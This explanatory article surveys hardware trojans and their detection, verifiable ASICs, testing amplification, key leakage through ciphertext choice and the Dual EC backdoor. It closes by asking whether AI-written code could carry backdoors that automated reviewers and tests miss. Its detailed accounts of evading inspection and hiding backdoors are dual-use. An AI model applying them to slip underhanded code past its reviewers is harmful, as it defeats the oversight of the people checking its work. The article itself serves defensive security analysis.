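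Finding out exactly what a chip contains means examining millions or billions of transistors under layers of metal wiring, which normally destroys the chip. Even trojan-free chips made from the same layout differ slightly, because tiny manufacturing variations make some transistors faster than others. An inspector therefore has to decide which differences matter, whereas a file can be rejected for a single wrong bit. Inspectors can test the chip more thoroughly, measure it while it runs, or photograph its insides.

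### Tests aimed at rare signals

To steer tests towards rare events, as in the experiment on the OpenRISC processor, testers first find the wires that seldom take a particular value, because an attacker will probably connect the trigger to those.

An established scoring method called SCOAP gives each wire three numbers: how hard it is to set the wire to 0 (C₀), how hard it is to set it to 1 (C₁), and how hard it is to observe its value at one of the chip's outputs (O). Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, combine them into a rarity score:

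R = max(C₀, C₁) + α × O, with α between 0.5 and 1

The chip's inputs have C₀ = C₁ = 1. The output of an AND gate is 1 only if all its inputs are 1, so its C₁ is the sum of the inputs' C₁ values plus 1. One 0 is enough to make the output 0, so its C₀ is the smallest of the inputs' C₀ values plus 1. If a balanced tree of 31 two-input AND gates combines 32 of the chip's inputs into one signal, the signal has a C₁ of 63 and a C₀ of 6. A tester would therefore look for inputs that set it to 1.

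However, the tester cannot tell from the score which rare wires the attacker has combined, and there are about 41 billion ways to choose four wires from the 1,000 rarest. The payload must also have an effect that the tester can see. *Mitigating Hardware Trojan Risks in the Global IC Supply Chain*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, found that a chip's power use clearly shows when a trojan becomes active, but the tester still has to find the trigger.

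### Measuring a chip against a clean one

A dormant trojan still affects the chip a little, because the gates that watch for the trigger use power and slow down the wires they connect to. Inspectors can look for these effects without setting off the trojan, by measuring side channels such as power use, signal delays or electromagnetic radiation and comparing them with those of a *golden chip*, a chip known to be correct and free of trojans.

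Small trojans are hard to detect because they are lost among the normal differences between chips. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues, 2015) reports that side-channel analysis can typically detect trojans down to between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the size of the design. For the 1.79-million-gate processor that King and colleagues altered, that limit would be about 180 to 1,800 gates. Their trojans of 959 and 1,341 gates fall within this range, so side-channel analysis might or might not reveal them. A trojan made of a capacitor and one gate is far below the range.

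Sensors inside the chip can measure more precisely. The Waterloo thesis used networks of ring oscillators, which are loops of gates whose switching speed changes when nearby circuits draw more power. The networks separated all the clean devices from the infected ones in a 28-nanometer technology, but the test used only one trojan. Dubrova and colleagues point out that a dishonest factory can also alter the detection circuits so that they never report the trojan.

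A golden chip is also hard to find when every chip comes from the same suspect factory. Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, tried to do without one. They placed a thin diamond on an FPGA and used it to photograph the magnetic field of the currents inside. Software then sorted the images into groups without labels showing which came from a circuit with a trojan. The method worked for triggers that took up at least 0.5% of the logic, ten times the share of King's smaller trojan. Presumably it would fail if the factory had altered every chip in the same way, since there would be no clean group to compare with.

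Inspectors can also measure a few chips and then take them apart. If the insides match the layout, the measurements can serve as the golden reference for the rest.

### Comparing a chip with its layout under a microscope

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well this works on four chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometer generations. Smaller numbers mean smaller, denser circuits.

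Moos had designed the chips for his doctorate. Nobody can add a trojan to a finished chip, so he altered the design files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. This creates the same kind of mismatch between chip and design as altering the chip would. The other team received the chips and the altered files and had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were.

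Engineers build digital circuits from *standard cells*, ready-made blocks that each contain a gate or a flip-flop, and put filler cells in the gaps. At four places on each chip there was a logic cell where the altered file showed a filler, as if the factory had added a gate. At six others there was a different logic cell from the one in the file, as if the factory had swapped it. The inspection had five steps:

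1. The inspectors milled and etched the silicon away from the back of the chip until they reached the layer that contains the cells.
2. They photographed this layer in sections with a scanning electron microscope, which uses a beam of electrons instead of light, and joined the images.
3. Software matched the joined image to the design file and cut out a picture of every cell.
4. Where the file showed a filler, the software looked for *contacts*, the vertical connections between a cell and its wiring. They appear as bright dots, and a filler has none.
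5. Where the file showed a logic cell, the software compared the picture with another cell of the same type on the same chip.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Swapped cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
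| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and the software raised 517 false alarms. Dust or debris on the chips caused 161 of these. The university's announcement reports about 500 false alarms in more than 1.5 million cells, but the cell counts in the table add up to 3.41 million. The smaller number may exclude filler cells.

Only about one in 15 flagged cells was a real change, but the false alarms are manageable because a person can check a flagged cell by looking at its picture. At a minute each, checking all 554 would take about nine hours.

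The inspectors found all 16 added cells, even at 28 nanometers. This suggests that inspection could also detect the trojans that Perez and Pagliarini inserted into a finished layout, because those consisted of gates added in the gaps.

The method assumes that the layout is clean, so it would not find a trojan hidden in the design source. The images also show only the cell layer, so they would not show a change made only to the wires above it.

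### How many chips to take apart

The inspection destroys the chip, so it can only cover a sample. Ashok and colleagues warn that a factory may put a trojan into only part of a batch. If it altered 1% of a large batch and the inspectors take apart 50 chips chosen at random, the chance that all 50 are clean is 0.99^50, or about 60%.

| Share of chips altered | Chance that a sample of 50 misses them all | Sample needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
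|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 1% | 60% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

Photographing 299 of the 28-nanometer chips at 36 hours each would take one microscope almost 15 months. Puschner's team photographed slightly less than one square millimeter of that chip, and many commercial chips are much larger.

The table's figures hold only if inspectors recognize every altered chip they open. If 1% of the chips had a trojan made by swapping a single cell, and inspectors noticed half of such swaps, as at 28 nanometers, the chance of finding no trojan in a sample of 50 chips would rise to 78%.

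Inspecting even a small sample is likely to expose a factory that alters every chip. To alter only some, the factory needs a second set of *masks*, the templates it uses to print the circuit onto silicon. Ashok and colleagues think the extra cost could be worthwhile for an attacker who wants to obtain bank account information or interfere with a military operation.

### Changes to the dopants

An attacker may not need to add or swap any cells. Pure silicon conducts electricity poorly, so manufacturers add small amounts of other atoms, called *dopants*, of two types, n and p. In 2013, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues published an attack that gives a few transistors the wrong type of dopant, so that the affected gate always outputs 1 or always outputs 0. They extended the attack in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2014).

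The trojan does not change any wires. According to the 2013 paper, as quoted in Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans*, the trojans resist most detection techniques, including detailed optical inspection and comparison with golden chips.

They tried the attack on the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator produces 128-bit numbers by encrypting a 128-bit seed with a 128-bit key. The trojan sets the whole key and 96 bits of the seed to constants that the attacker knows. Only 32 bits vary, so the attacker can find a number that should have been impossible to guess in at most 4.3 billion tries. The output still passes statistical tests of randomness, because good encryption produces random-looking results even if only a few bits of its input change.

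The generator also tests itself whenever the chip is switched on. It processes a fixed series of test patterns, compresses the results into a 32-bit signature, and compares this with a stored value. A wrong circuit has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of producing the right signature. An attacker who knows the patterns can simulate the circuit with different constants until one set passes. Dubrova and colleagues estimate that this takes about two billion attempts on average.

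They therefore propose making the test patterns depend on a secret key that the owner chooses and programs into the chip after manufacture. As with diverse double-compiling (DDC), the attacker then has to act before the defender chooses the test.

Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that dopants are visible under an electron microscope once a chip is polished down to its contacts. The microscope's beam knocks electrons out of the surface, leaving it positively charged, and this charge pulls some of the electrons back before they reach the detector. A contact connected to a large conducting region quickly gets new electrons and loses the charge, so it looks bright, while one connected to a small region looks dark. The type of dopant affects the size of the region, so the wrong type changes the contact's brightness.

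However, this method can require many images. Sugawara and colleagues estimate that 77 images would cover an encryption circuit of 15,000 gates at moderate magnification, but distinguishing every combination of dopants can take 16 times as many, or about 1,200. They also used an old 180-nanometer technology. In *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (2025), Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues used the same effect with an ion beam to read secret data from the permanent memory of a 40-nanometer chip. They were not looking for a trojan, but their result suggests that this kind of imaging also works at smaller sizes.

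The original claim that dopant trojans escape inspection was therefore too strong. Dubrova and colleagues knew of Sugawara's result but still considered these trojans extremely difficult to find in a large modern chip. Nobody is likely to photograph millions of cells at the highest magnification without a specific reason to suspect the chip.

### Cells that look alike and do the opposite

Puschner's team missed three swaps, perhaps because the images were blurry or because the cells really do look alike. The team hoped that better microscopes and software would find them. In March 2026, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues used the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* to test whether those improvements would be enough.

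To reduce the effect of blur and dust, they combined 50 pictures of each type of cell into one map of its contacts. They then compared all pairs of cells that have the same width but different functions, since an attacker can swap such cells without moving their neighbors. The similarity score is the share of contacts that match, so a pair with 12 of 16 matching contacts scores 0.75.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
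|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Pairs with identical contacts | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Puschner's swapped cells found by the new method | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False alarms of the new method | 30 | over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

Most of the false alarms at 65 nanometers came from bright spots in the images that the software mistook for contacts. Better software found the three swaps that had been missed. But Puschner's team had swapped cells at random. An attacker can choose two cells with identical contacts, and then even a perfect image of the contacts would not reveal the swap.

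Most of the very similar cells are logical opposites. For example, a buffer passes its input on unchanged, while an inverter turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Dorschel and colleagues used such pairs to add a backdoor to the layout of Ibex, an openly published processor. They swapped three cells in a 65-nanometer version and two in a 28-nanometer version, without moving any wires. After the swaps, the circuit that checks whether a program may use protected parts of the computer always allows access.

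This attack's designers acknowledge that it has no trigger, so any test in which an ordinary program tries to read protected memory would reveal it. Adding a trigger would require many more swaps. The designers also never had the chip manufactured, though they had pictures of almost all the cells from Puschner's chips. The experiment shows that a dangerous change can pass a visual inspection, but not that it could also pass a good functional check.

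Designers can avoid the problem by not using the look-alike cells. For the 28-nanometer processor, excluding nine types of cell increased its area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. The factory could still insert the excluded cells, but they would look different from any cells they replaced.

### Whether the layout itself is clean

Comparing a chip with its layout is useful only if someone has checked the design. Researchers have trained AI models to look for trojans in gate lists, mostly using public examples with at most tens of thousands of gates. Popryho and colleagues built a generator to test these detectors on designs closer to commercial size.

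The generator uses SCOAP scores to find rare wires and inserts a trigger and payload near them, using patterns that a language model wrote in advance. Another program then checks that the circuit behaves as before while the trigger is inactive. The payloads are harmless imitations, so the altered designs are safe to share. The largest altered design has 1.78 million nodes and 9.7 million connections.

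They tested three detectors, all trained on the small public examples:

- HW2VEC could not process the four largest designs. On the second-smallest, it was no better than chance at recognizing the rarest 1% of wires.
- Netwise processed all the designs but became less sensitive on the larger ones.
- NetVGE did best, with an accuracy of 49–70%. It highlighted parts of the affected regions but did not identify the exact trigger. (If half the cases contained a trojan, guessing would be right 50% of the time.)

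Partin-Vaisband helped develop both Netwise and NetVGE, so the test was not an attempt to discredit rival tools. Training on larger designs might improve the results, but Popryho and colleagues think there is a more basic problem. A large design doesn't fit into memory, so the software divides it into pieces and can cut the long path that connects a trigger to its payload. For now, a clean result from such a detector is weak evidence that the layout contains no trojan.

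### Checking the chip that people will use

Taking a chip apart destroys it, so inspectors can't check the chips that go into devices this way. Even if they could check every chip at the factory without damage, somebody could replace one later. Huang notes that couriers, customs officials and warehouse workers could have the opportunity, and that, more simply, a customer could buy a product, tamper with it and return it to the shop in its original box.

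Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. Huang (2020), in *Trustable Hardware as a TOCTOU Problem*, compares it to checking a file's hash on the server and then downloading the file. A software user can close the gap by hashing the file on their own machine just before running it.

*Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes a way to inspect a chip without removing it from its device. The inspector shines infrared light with a wavelength of about 1,050 nanometers at the back of the chip. Silicon is transparent to this light, so a slightly modified digital camera can photograph the circuit's metal from behind. The chip still works afterwards. According to Hackaday's *Bunnie Peeks Inside ICs with IR* (2023), the method depends on newer packages that leave the back of the silicon exposed.

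*Andrew "bunnie" Huang's IRIS Robot Peers Behind Silicon Chips* quotes Huang as saying that, for his first pictures of chips, he picked every sharp image from dozens of fuzzy ones. He has since built a robot that takes the pictures automatically.

Ordinary light microscopes can't show details much smaller than half the wavelength of the light, or about 500 nanometers for the infrared light used here. The method therefore shows large and medium-sized parts of the circuit, but not individual contacts in a 28-nanometer chip. Huang proposes combining it with self-tests that check the small details. A self-test alone is not convincing, because a malicious chip could contain an extra circuit that fakes the right answers. The infrared picture is meant to rule out a circuit large enough to do that. It would not show two swapped cells, so finding them would still depend on the tests.

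Another approach is to make small trojans useless. Huang chose an FPGA for his own secure communication device. The user can have the design software place the circuit at random, so someone who tampers with a few cells in the factory doesn't know what those cells will do. An attacker could try to cover all possible placements, but Huang expects this would make the chip noticeably larger, which an X-ray could reveal. He admits the protection is not perfect.

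### What diverse double-compiling would need for chips

Wheeler thinks DDC can be applied to hardware too. Presumably the defender would have the design processed by independent tools and manufactured in a second factory, then compare the two chips. Wheeler sees one legal and one technical obstacle.

The legal obstacle is that DDC needs the complete source, and chip designers and manufacturers increasingly aren't allowed to know everything that is supposed to be on a chip. They buy parts of the design from other companies, which typically forbid them to obtain or use this information.

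The technical obstacle is that there is no meaningful test of whether two chips are equal. Wheeler suggests that electron microscopes might help, and he is hopeful about *ptychographic laminography*, an X-ray method that can image a chip in detail without damaging it. But Dorschel and colleagues note that such X-ray methods so far need a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. An inspector could use one for a few important chips, but not for every chip a factory ships.

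Even a nondestructive image would not be enough if two cells with opposite functions looked the same in it. Dorschel and colleagues therefore want manufacturers to require every type of cell in a library to have a unique pattern of contacts.

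## Checking every output, and what the maker can still choose

A buyer who can't establish that a chip is clean can instead check each result before using it. This catches a wrong result whatever trigger caused it.

A buyer could repeat every calculation on trusted hardware, but a buyer whose trusted hardware is fast enough doesn't need the untrusted chip. A buyer could also get the same chip from two factories and compare the results, but very few factories can make the most advanced chips, and the two might collude.

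### A slow chip that checks a fast one

In *Verifiable ASICs* (2016), Wahby, Howald and colleagues propose using two ASICs, which are chips designed for one task. An advanced but untrusted factory makes a fast chip that produces each result with a proof that it is correct. A trusted factory with older technology makes a slower chip that checks the proofs.

Producing a proof takes far more work than the calculation itself, at least 100,000 times more in earlier proof systems and usually more than 10 million times. But the efficiency gap between chip factories can be even larger. A circuit's area shrinks with the square of its smallest feature and its energy use with the cube, so the product of the two shrinks with the fifth power. If one factory's features are 40 times smaller than another's, the product is 40^5, or about 100 million, times smaller. Wahby and colleagues give India, whose factories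 were 25 years behind, as an example of a gap this large.

Their system, Zebra, handles calculations that consist of layers of additions and multiplications modulo a large prime. It relies on a method for checking a long sum without adding it up. For example, suppose the fast chip has to add the values of f(a, b) = 1 + 2a + 3b + 4ab for the four cases where a and b are each 0 or 1. The correct sum is 1 + 3 + 4 + 10 = 18, but the chip outputs 20.

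1. The fast chip has to send a formula for f(t, 0) + f(t, 1). The correct one is 5 + 8t. The slow chip adds the formula's values at t = 0 and t = 1 and compares the total with the reported sum. The correct formula gives 18, so the fast chip must send a wrong one to match 20, such as 5 + 10t.
2. The slow chip picks a random number, say 7. The wrong formula gives 75 there, while the correct value is 61. The fast chip now has to support the claim that f(7, 0) + f(7, 1) is 75.
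3. It must send a formula for f(7, t). The correct one is 15 + 31t, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 61. A wrong one that gives 75 is 15 + 45t.
4. The slow chip picks another random number, say 4, and calculates f(7, 4) itself. It gets 139, but the formula gives 195, so it rejects the result.

Two different straight lines meet at most once, so a wrong formula passes a round only if the slow chip happens to pick the number where it meets the correct one. Zebra's formulas are curves that can meet twice. The slow chip must pick its number after the fast chip has sent the formula, because otherwise the fast chip could send a wrong formula that gives the right value at that number. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. In Zebra, the last step leads to a claim about the previous layer of the calculation, and the procedure repeats until it reaches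 the inputs, which the slow chip has.

For a calculation with 20 layers of 16,384 operations each and a 61-bit prime, the paper's error formula gives a chance of about 6 in 10^16 that a wrong result passes. This holds however much computing power the fast chip has and whatever its maker planned.

### When the proofs are worth their cost

Wahby and colleagues compared Zebra with a chip from the trusted factory that does the whole calculation itself. Zebra was better only if the trusted factory was more than a decade behind and the calculation involved tens of thousands of additions and multiplications. Two real calculations met these conditions:

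- The number theoretic transform is a relative of the Fourier transform, which engineers use in signal processing. With 1,024 inputs Zebra roughly matched the trusted chip, and with more inputs it was two to three times better.
- For multiplications on an elliptic curve, a common step in encryption, Zebra was about twice as good when it handled several hundred at once.

Checking uses most of the energy. For a transform with 8,192 inputs, the slow chip that does the checking uses about 17,000 microjoules, and the fast chip uses about 220. The total is orders of magnitude more than the fast chip would use for the same calculation without a check. These figures come from simulations and a cost model, because the researchers did not have the chips made.

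Comparisons and operations on individual bits make the list of additions and multiplications very long, so most ordinary programs are unsuitable. A buyer who trusts a modern processor is better off using it.

The slow chip also needs data prepared in advance and delivered on a hard drive. Preparing the data for one run takes work proportional to the size of the whole calculation. In a 2017 abstract listed on the research portal CPS-VO, Wahby and others acknowledge that the cost calculations for verifiable ASICs ignored this preparation.

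The proof covers only the reported result. A trojan in the fast chip could still send secrets out by radio or through the chip's power use, so Wahby and colleagues assume that the fast chip is isolated from everything except the slow one. The trojan could also stop the chip from producing valid proofs, which would leave the buyer without results.

### Testing a random number of times

*Testing amplification* avoids the proofs by using ordinary tests to support a guarantee about later use. *Private Circuits III* (Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert, 2016) showed how this can be done. The method covers only *digital* trojans, which receive their trigger and deliver their payload through the chip's normal inputs and outputs. *Trojan-Resilience without Cryptography* (Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2021) calls a trigger that is one particular input a *cheat code* and one that counts the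 chip's runs a *time bomb*.

To block cheat codes, a small trusted circuit called the *master* splits each input into random-looking pieces and gives them to three untrusted chips. The chips calculate the result together, and none of them receives the original input. An attacker who chooses the input therefore can't deliver a cheat code to any chip. The chips also can't distinguish tests from real use, because they receive random-looking data in both.

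To guard against time bombs, the tester runs each group of three a random number of times between 1 and *t*. Suppose the buyer then uses the group *n* times, and one of its chips misbehaves from its millionth run on. That chip passes the tests and does damage only if the number of tests is one of the *n* values just below a million. The chance of this is at most *n*/*t*, whichever run the attacker chose as the trigger.

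The buyer reduces this chance by using λ groups, each tested a different number of times, and having the master take a majority vote. An attacker then needs about half the groups to fail during the same short period of use. Bronchain, Dassy and colleagues (2018), in *Implementing Trojan-Resilient Hardware from (Mostly) Untrusted Components Designed by Colluding Manufacturers*, give this bound on the probability of a wrong output, where the exponent is λ/2 rounded up:

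(4*n*/*t*)^⌈λ/2⌉

They built one group from commercial FPGAs and projected that, after seven days of testing, 13 groups could encrypt one gigabit of data with a probability of a wrong output of at most 2^−89. This assumes connections between the chips 20 times faster than the prototype's. At the prototype's 2.3 megabits per second, the same formula gives a bound of about 2^−59.

Dziembowski and colleagues revised their paper in 2020 to fix a bug in the statement of its first theorem, so the exact numbers from 2018 need some caution. The later summary by Chakraborty and colleagues gives a result of the same general form, in which the outputs are correct for up to about half as many uses as there were tests, and the chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of groups.

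All the untrusted chips can come from one dishonest factory. The master needs only a few hundred gates, about a tenth as many as the smallest published AES cipher circuits, so it is much easier to inspect. The main drawback is that the guarantee lasts for only *n* uses.

Chakraborty and colleagues also studied a much simpler scheme that uses 12 copies of the original chip. The master sends each input to a random selection of them and stops if their results differ. If testers try up to *T* inputs on each copy, the scheme will almost certainly catch trojans that give wrong results on much more than one input in *T*.

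| | Proof with each result | Testing amplification | Comparing copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the untrusted factory makes | A redesigned chip that also produces proofs | Groups of three redesigned chips | 12 copies of the original design |
| What the trusted part does | Checks proofs | Splits inputs and takes a vote | Compares results |
| What the buyer gets | Accepted results are correct | Correct results for a limited number of uses | At most about one wrong result in *T* |
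| Main gap | The chip can stop working | Physical triggers and leaks | Inputs that an attacker chooses, and chips that remember earlier inputs |

Comparing copies does not protect secrets well. Chakraborty and colleagues note that if an attacker can see the results, the few wrong ones that remain are enough to leak a secret key.

### Leaking a key through correct messages

If a task has several correct answers, a device can pass information to an attacker through its choice of answer, so the attacker may not need any wrong results.

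Encryption is the standard example. The sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender's device usually mixes a fresh random value into each message, because otherwise the same message would always produce the same *ciphertext* (the encrypted text) and an eavesdropper could notice repetitions. A 128-bit random value allows 2^128 different ciphertexts for each message, and all of them decrypt correctly.

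*Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) analyzes a device that exploits this freedom. Its maker has built in a second key, known only to the maker, and a *keyed function* that uses this key to turn any ciphertext into a 0 or a 1. To anyone without the maker's key, these bits look like coin tosses.

Suppose the user's key begins with 1, 0, 1. For the first message, the device draws a random value, uses it to encrypt the message and applies the keyed function to the ciphertext. It repeats this until the result is 1. It does the same for the second message until the result is 0, and for the third until the result is 1. Anyone who intercepts the messages and has the maker's key can apply the function to each ciphertext and read off the user's key.

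Each draw has a one in two chance of giving the right bit, so the device needs two draws per message on average. To leak *k* bits in one message, it needs about 2^*k* draws.

| Bits leaked per message | Average draws per message | Messages needed for a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 128 |
| 4 | 16 | 32 |
| 8 | 256 | 16 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 8 |

Decrypting every message and comparing it with the original would not reveal the hidden behavior, because the device encrypts every input correctly. The device would also pass a check that each ciphertext comes from the right key and some random value.

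Bellare and colleagues proved that no practical test can find a pattern in the ciphertexts, even if the users know their own keys. Suppose there are *d* possible random values. The keyed function labels each one 0 or 1, and the device picks at random from those with the right label. Since the labels look like coin tosses, every random value is equally likely to be chosen, just as in an honest device. The only exception is when all *d* values have the wrong label, which happens with probability 2^−*d*.

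They measure a test's success on a scale from 0, for a test that does no better than guessing, to 1, for one that is always right. After *q* messages, no test can score more than *q*/2^*d*, plus a term for how well somebody without the maker's key can distinguish the keyed function from a random one. With only seven random bits, *d* is 128, and a billion messages give a first term of about 3 × 10^−30. The second term is negligible for a good function. The theorem assumes that different random values give different ciphertexts, which is true of most common schemes. (Cryptographers have since proved comparable results about backdoors in some trained AI models.)

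"Undetectable" here refers only to tests of the output. A reader of the device's source code could notice that it draws several values for one message, and diverse double-compiling or a reproducible build could help show that the executable matches the source. The analysis also leaves out timing. A device that leaks 16 bits per message would probably be noticeably slow, but one that draws only two values might not be.

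### Dual EC, a standard with unexplained constants

In 2006 the US standards agency, NIST, published a standard with several methods for generating random numbers, which encryption programs use to create keys. One of the methods, Dual EC, came from the National Security Agency (NSA). According to the history *Dual EC* (2015), the NSA controlled how NIST and the industry standards body ANSI handled it.

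Dual EC uses an *elliptic curve*, a set of points that can be added together. Multiplying a point by a number means adding it to itself that many times. This is fast, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards and find the number from the two points. The standard specifies two points, *P* and *Q*, and the generator keeps a secret number *s*. In each round it does the following, where x( ) means the first coordinate of a point:

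1. It calculates *r* = x(*sP*).
2. It outputs x(*rQ*) without the first 16 bits.
3. It replaces *s* with x(*rP*).

At a cryptography conference in August 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, pointed out that the standard did not state where *Q* came from. A number *e* with *eQ* = *P* must exist, and somebody who knows it can predict the generator:

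1. The attacker sees one output and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. This gives a list of candidates for the point *rQ*.
2. The attacker multiplies each candidate by *e*. For the right one, *e*(*rQ*) = *r*(*eQ*) = *rP*.
3. The first coordinate of *rP* is the generator's next secret number. The attacker uses it to calculate the next output, and compares this with the real one to eliminate the wrong candidates.

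According to Project Bullrun's *The basic back door*, the attacker needs 32 bytes of output. On the smallest curve, one round produces 30 bytes, and two more bytes are enough to rule out nearly all the wrong candidates. The attacker can then calculate everything the generator will produce, including secret keys.

Finding *e* for two given points is impractical, but somebody who chooses the points can easily pick *e* first and multiply one point by it to get the other. Shumow and Ferguson did not claim that anybody had done this.

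A program that implements Dual EC exactly as published passes every functional check, and its executable can perfectly match clean source code. If there is a backdoor, it is in the specification, and its only trace is the relation between two constants.

Others had noticed problems earlier. The timeline *Dual EC DRBG*, archived from Wikipedia, records that in March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen showed how to predict output bits slightly better than chance, with an advantage of 0.0011. The bias was too large for a good generator, though it did not reveal the backdoor. Two weeks later Daniel Brown published a proof of security that depended on assumptions about *Q*. According to slides by John Kelsey of NIST, quoted in Project Bullrun, somebody first raised the issue in a meeting of the X9 standards committee.

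Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* (2014) offers a theory about why NIST changed Dual EC in March 2007. In this theory, NIST had added an option to mix extra input into the generator, which unintentionally broke the backdoor, and the NSA then persuaded NIST to make a change that repaired it. The page's writers asked NIST to explain the change publicly.

NIST kept Dual EC in its standard for years after the 2007 warning. The security expert Bruce Schneier brought the warning to a wider audience that November in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, where he wrote that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor". In September 2013 the New York Times reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST then advised people not to use Dual EC and later removed it from the standard.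 In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened the product.

Nobody has published *e* for the standard's points, so the mathematics shows that a backdoor was possible. The evidence that the NSA intended one comes from documents and circumstances. Somebody else can also take over the backdoor once a product contains such a generator. In December 2015, the network equipment maker Juniper announced that it had found unauthorized code in its firewall software. Juniper had used Dual EC with its own *Q*, and researchers found that the intruders had replaced that *Q* with another.

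### Allowing only one correct output

The most direct way to prevent leaks through correct outputs is to allow only one correct output each time. For encryption, the sender and receiver can both count the messages and use the count in place of a random value. Repeated messages still give different ciphertexts, but the device cannot choose which one to output.

Even if an honest device always produces the same ciphertext for the same input, the receiver must reject every alternative, since a dishonest device could use the alternatives to leak information. Bellare and colleagues call a scheme with this property a *unique-ciphertext* scheme, and prove that a device whose ciphertexts always decrypt correctly cannot leak anything through them. Even someone with the maker's key has exactly zero advantage in telling such a device from an honest one.

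Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering (2015) argue in *A More Cautious Approach to Security Against Mass Surveillance* that assuming ciphertexts always decrypt correctly severely limits the attacker, and that even slightly weakening this assumption changes the result. For example, a device might send the key in place of one ciphertext when it receives a particular message. That output would not decrypt correctly, but if the trigger message is long, nobody would hit it in a test. A small trusted circuit could catch this by decrypting every ciphertext before it leaves the device and stopping any that fail.

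A maker can also tamper with decryption instead of encryption. In *Subverting Decryption in AEAD*, Armour and Poettering describe such attacks on schemes that earlier researchers considered resistant. A receiver has to accept or reject each message, and an attacker who can see which it does may learn something from that choice.

### Generating constants by a public rule

The designers of a standard can remove suspicion about its constants by publishing the rule that produced them. For instance, they could hash a well-known phrase and turn the result into a point on the curve. This would have answered the objection to Dual EC, because finding *e* for such a point on a 256-bit curve would take even the designers roughly 2^128 steps.

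However, the designers can still choose the rule. They decide whether to start from the digits of π, e or √2, how many digits to use, which hash function to apply, in what order to read the bytes, and what to do if the result is unsuitable. Twenty such decisions with two reasonable options each give about a million different rules. If one constant in a million has a weakness that only the designers know about, they have about a 65% chance of finding a rule that produces a weak constant. They can then publish that rule, and it will look as natural as the others.

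This works only for weaknesses that are reasonably common among the possible constants. It would not have helped somebody who wanted to know *e*, because calculating it is impractical whichever rule they choose. The designers could prevent it in other cases by fixing the rule before anybody can calculate its results, for example by including a number that a public lottery will draw later.

### Letting the checker supply the randomness

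Some tasks, such as creating a new key, need randomness. The checker can supply the random value, so that only one ciphertext is correct, and a proof like Zebra's could in principle confirm that the device produced it. This would currently take a lot of computation, because common ciphers such as AES work largely on bits, which Zebra handles inefficiently.

If the user doesn't fully trust the checker either, the device and the checker can each contribute a random number and combine the two. A device that sees the checker's number first can choose its own to produce any result, so it has to commit to its number beforehand, for example by sending a hash of it.

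The checker also needs a good source of randomness, and Dual EC was supposed to be one. Combining several independent generators reduces the risk of relying on a bad one. If the checker combines their outputs with XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree, the result is unpredictable as long as at least one of the generators is. Bronchain and colleagues use the same principle in their trusted master.

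Even when a device's outputs are fully determined, its maker can still control when it sends them. Bellare and colleagues note that small delays between messages might be enough to transmit a key. Colombo and Vizár (2025) proved that no encryption scheme alone can protect users if an attacker both replaces the encryption program and gets keys out by another route. The device therefore has to be isolated, like the fast chip in Zebra, and a trusted part has to control what leaves it and when.

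## AI as the untrusted maker

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic measured this itself, by counting lines. Its typical engineer now adds eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and human review has become a bottleneck.

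An automated Claude reviewer also reads each proposed change. Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs were accidental, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well the reviewer would catch underhanded code.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a larger experiment from early 2026, in which Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler in Rust. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. To find bugs, Carlini's test program compiled most of the kernel with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the files the new compiler had built.

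This method finds mistakes that break the kernel, but it would miss a backdoor like Thompson's because the kernel would still work normally. Carlini, who used to test products by attacking them, warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done. Reading Carlini's compiler at the speed somebody checked the pnut script would take about 160 hours, or four working weeks.

### The model as an artifact

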